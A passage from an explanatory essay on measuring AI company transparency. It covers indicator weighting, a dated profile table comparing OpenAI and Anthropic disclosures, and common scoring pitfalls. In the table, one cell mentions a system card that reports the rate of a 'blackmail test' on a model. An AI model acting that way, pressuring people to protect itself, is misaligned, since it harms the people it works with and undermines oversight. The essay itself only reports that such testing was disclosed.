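| Weight them equally, voluntary items only | 70% | 50% | Which firm discloses more where both are free to choose? |

All three calculations are correct. The first two give different leaders because the assessor wrote twice as many technical indicators as political ones, so pooling gives technical disclosure two-thirds of the weight. Firm A leads when technical disclosure has more than 60% of the weight, and firm B leads when it has less. If the assessor split each political question into two, and both halves got the same answer as before, A's pooled score would fall to 11 out of 20 (55%) and B's would rise to 13 out of 20 (65%). B would then lead, even though neither firm had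 disclosed anything new.

An index can reduce this problem by having about the same number of indicators for each subject. The transparency index's three domains are close in size, and its average score is about 41% with either pooled indicators or equally weighted domains. Individual companies' scores can still differ between the two methods.

The voluntary ranking doesn't depend on the weights in the same way, because A is ahead on technical disclosure and level on political disclosure. Leaving out the three compelled indicators may favor A unfairly, since it could have disclosed those facts but chose not to. Scoring A on all five political indicators would lower its average to 55%, still above B's 50%. But the firms would then be scored on different sets of indicators, so using only the shared voluntary ones gives a cleaner comparison.

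A plain description is more informative than any of these percentages. Firm A discloses much more about its technology, and firm B discloses more about its politics, mostly because it has to.

### A profile of OpenAI and Anthropic

A profile preserves that description by giving each category a row, with separate columns for compliance and voluntary disclosure. One possible result is "cannot be determined", which means that public documents are not enough to settle the question. "Not assessed" means that a document may well exist but still needs scoring. The two labels are separate so that readers can see how much work remains.

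The profile below describes the two companies on 4 December 2026. It has no total.

| Category | Company | Compliance | Voluntary disclosure | Cannot be determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI | Not assessed: EU summary of training content | For o3, no training compute (December 2025 index); Astra not assessed | Overlap between o3's training data and its tests |
| Models | Anthropic | Not assessed: EU summary of training content | For Claude 4, data sources but no training compute (December 2025 index); newest model not assessed | Overlap between Claude 4's training data and its tests |
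| Safety tests | OpenAI | Astra system card (3 September), which can serve as California's transparency report | Log of edits to the card; no attack count or threshold for prompt injection | Whether it has disclosed every incident it knows of |
| Safety tests | Anthropic | S-1 amendment (2 November): "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research | Claude 4 card (May 2025): conditions and rate for a blackmail test; newest card not assessed | When it learned of the break-ins it disclosed on 30 July |
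| Lobbying | OpenAI | Third-quarter LD-2 report: $1.53 million | Asked California to extend SB 53 after the July attack | What its lobbyists asked for in private |
| Lobbying | Anthropic | Third-quarter LD-2 report: $2.11 million | Endorsed SB 53 before it became law | What its lobbyists asked for in private |
| Election spending | OpenAI | No company gift in Leading the Future's reports to 14 October | Not assessed: policy on political spending | Any gifts to 501(c)(4) groups |
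| Election spending | Anthropic | No company gift to a super PAC shown | Two $20 million gifts to Public First Action (February and 21 July) | Any other gifts to 501(c)(4) groups |
| Accounts | OpenAI | No public accounts due yet | Announced its confidential draft filing (June) | Audited revenue and profit |
| Accounts | Anthropic | S-1, effective 18 November, with audited accounts for 2025 | Run rate of over $47 billion (May) | Chip prices blacked out in its contracts |
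| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI | Non-profit's 2024 tax return: has a written policy and yearly declarations | Said in March 2024 that it had strengthened the policy | Whether executives declared every interest |
| Conflicts of interest | Anthropic | S-1: voting control, and suppliers that are also investors | Not assessed: any policy beyond the filing | Whether executives declared every interest |

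The companies differ most clearly in their financial accounts, where Anthropic has published far more because it has listed its shares. This helps readers, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is more candid by choice.

The lobbying figures are comparable because both companies used the same accounting method. Anthropic spent 38% more, but this earns it no extra credit, because both companies met the same disclosure duty.

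On election spending, Anthropic earns credit for its two announcements, but the record doesn't show that OpenAI had any such gifts to announce.

The safety-test entries can't be ranked. OpenAI's system card is 16 months newer than the Anthropic card in the table, so any difference between their entries could come from the date rather than the company. Scoring the card for Anthropic's newest model would fix this.

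The conflicts rows also need care, because a company can meet a requirement without removing the conflict. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required its non-profit foundation to add a director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the foundation did so on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, making him one of two such directors out of 11. The appointment itself is conduct, so it stays out of the profile. The two boards' published lists of directors count as disclosure because readers can use them to check that count and see the overlap.

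Anthropic's most obvious conflict of interest involves its suppliers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), written when the October S-1 came out, reports that Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, and that Anthropic has committed to spend about $114.5 billion with Google and at least $110 billion with Amazon, another large investor. Anthropic isn't more conflicted than OpenAI just because these sums are much bigger than any executive's outside holdings in OpenAI's row. Investors can see the supplier deals and price them in, while an executive's undeclared stake could influence a decision without anyone knowing.

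### How scores go wrong

The most common error is scoring missing information as zero. Suppose a company meets 12 of 30 indicators, fails eight, and has ten that can't be determined. Counting the unknowns as failures gives 40%, and leaving them out gives 60%. Depending on the missing facts, the true figure could be anywhere from 40% (12 out of 30) to 73% (22 out of 30). Publishing that range is more honest than choosing one figure. If two companies' ranges overlap, their order is unclear. When an indicator covers only whether a company published something, an assessor who has searched properly and found nothing can still record a no.

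Missing survey answers may have affected the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades. The four lowest-ranked companies, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, didn't answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Regrading all nine companies from public documents alone would help show how much the missing answers mattered. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models. This argument serves Mistral's interests, but an assessor can test it by marking any indicator that makes no sense for a downloadable model as "not applicable" and checking whether Mistral's rank changes.

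Scores also stay in use after the models they describe have been replaced. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported the fall in the transparency index on 13 October 2026, ten months after the index came out and 17 months after its cutoff date for choosing models. The index had scored Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. A month after the article, PYMNTS reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a ranking of AI models. A published score should be labelled with the model's name and should expire when the company replaces that model.

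Companies should get credit for naming their auditor and publishing the audit report, rather than for announcing that they will be audited. Infobae reports that on 29 September executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. An indicator that gave credit for joining would have raised all six companies' scores that day, before any of them had published an audit.

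Later documents can also narrow what a company has announced. Anthropic's leaders have called for AI companies to pace the development of the most advanced models. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. An assessor who had already given Anthropic credit for the general call would have to revise the score.

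A stated motive deserves no credit either. Dina reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had delayed its listing to address safety concerns. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and the delay also postpones the publication of OpenAI's accounts.

In a survey, a company may claim something it hasn't disclosed elsewhere, such as that it tests every model before internal use, and the surveyor would have no way to confirm it. Publishing the answer under the company's name helps, because a former employee or a court could later contradict it. The assessor can also calculate each company's score with and without its survey answers, and should tell readers if a company's rank depends on unchecked statements.

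Finally, companies learn what earns points. To get a yes on the sample conflicts indicator, a company could publish a rule that executives step aside "where appropriate", as decided by the chief executive. The rule would qualify because it has a published text and names who applies it, but it would tell readers almost nothing. Publishing something only to gain a point isn't always bad, since a company that discloses its training compute for that reason has still disclosed it. It's a problem when a company can meet an indicator with wording that reveals little.

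One remedy is to change the questions, but frequent changes make it impossible to compare one year with the next, as happened to the transparency index in 2025. A reasonable compromise is to keep a fixed core of questions and add a few new ones each year that companies don't see until evidence collection has closed. A company that does well on the core and badly on the new questions has probably tailored its disclosures to the rubric. This inference requires the new questions to be about as hard as the core ones, which the assessor can check by seeing how other companies do on them.
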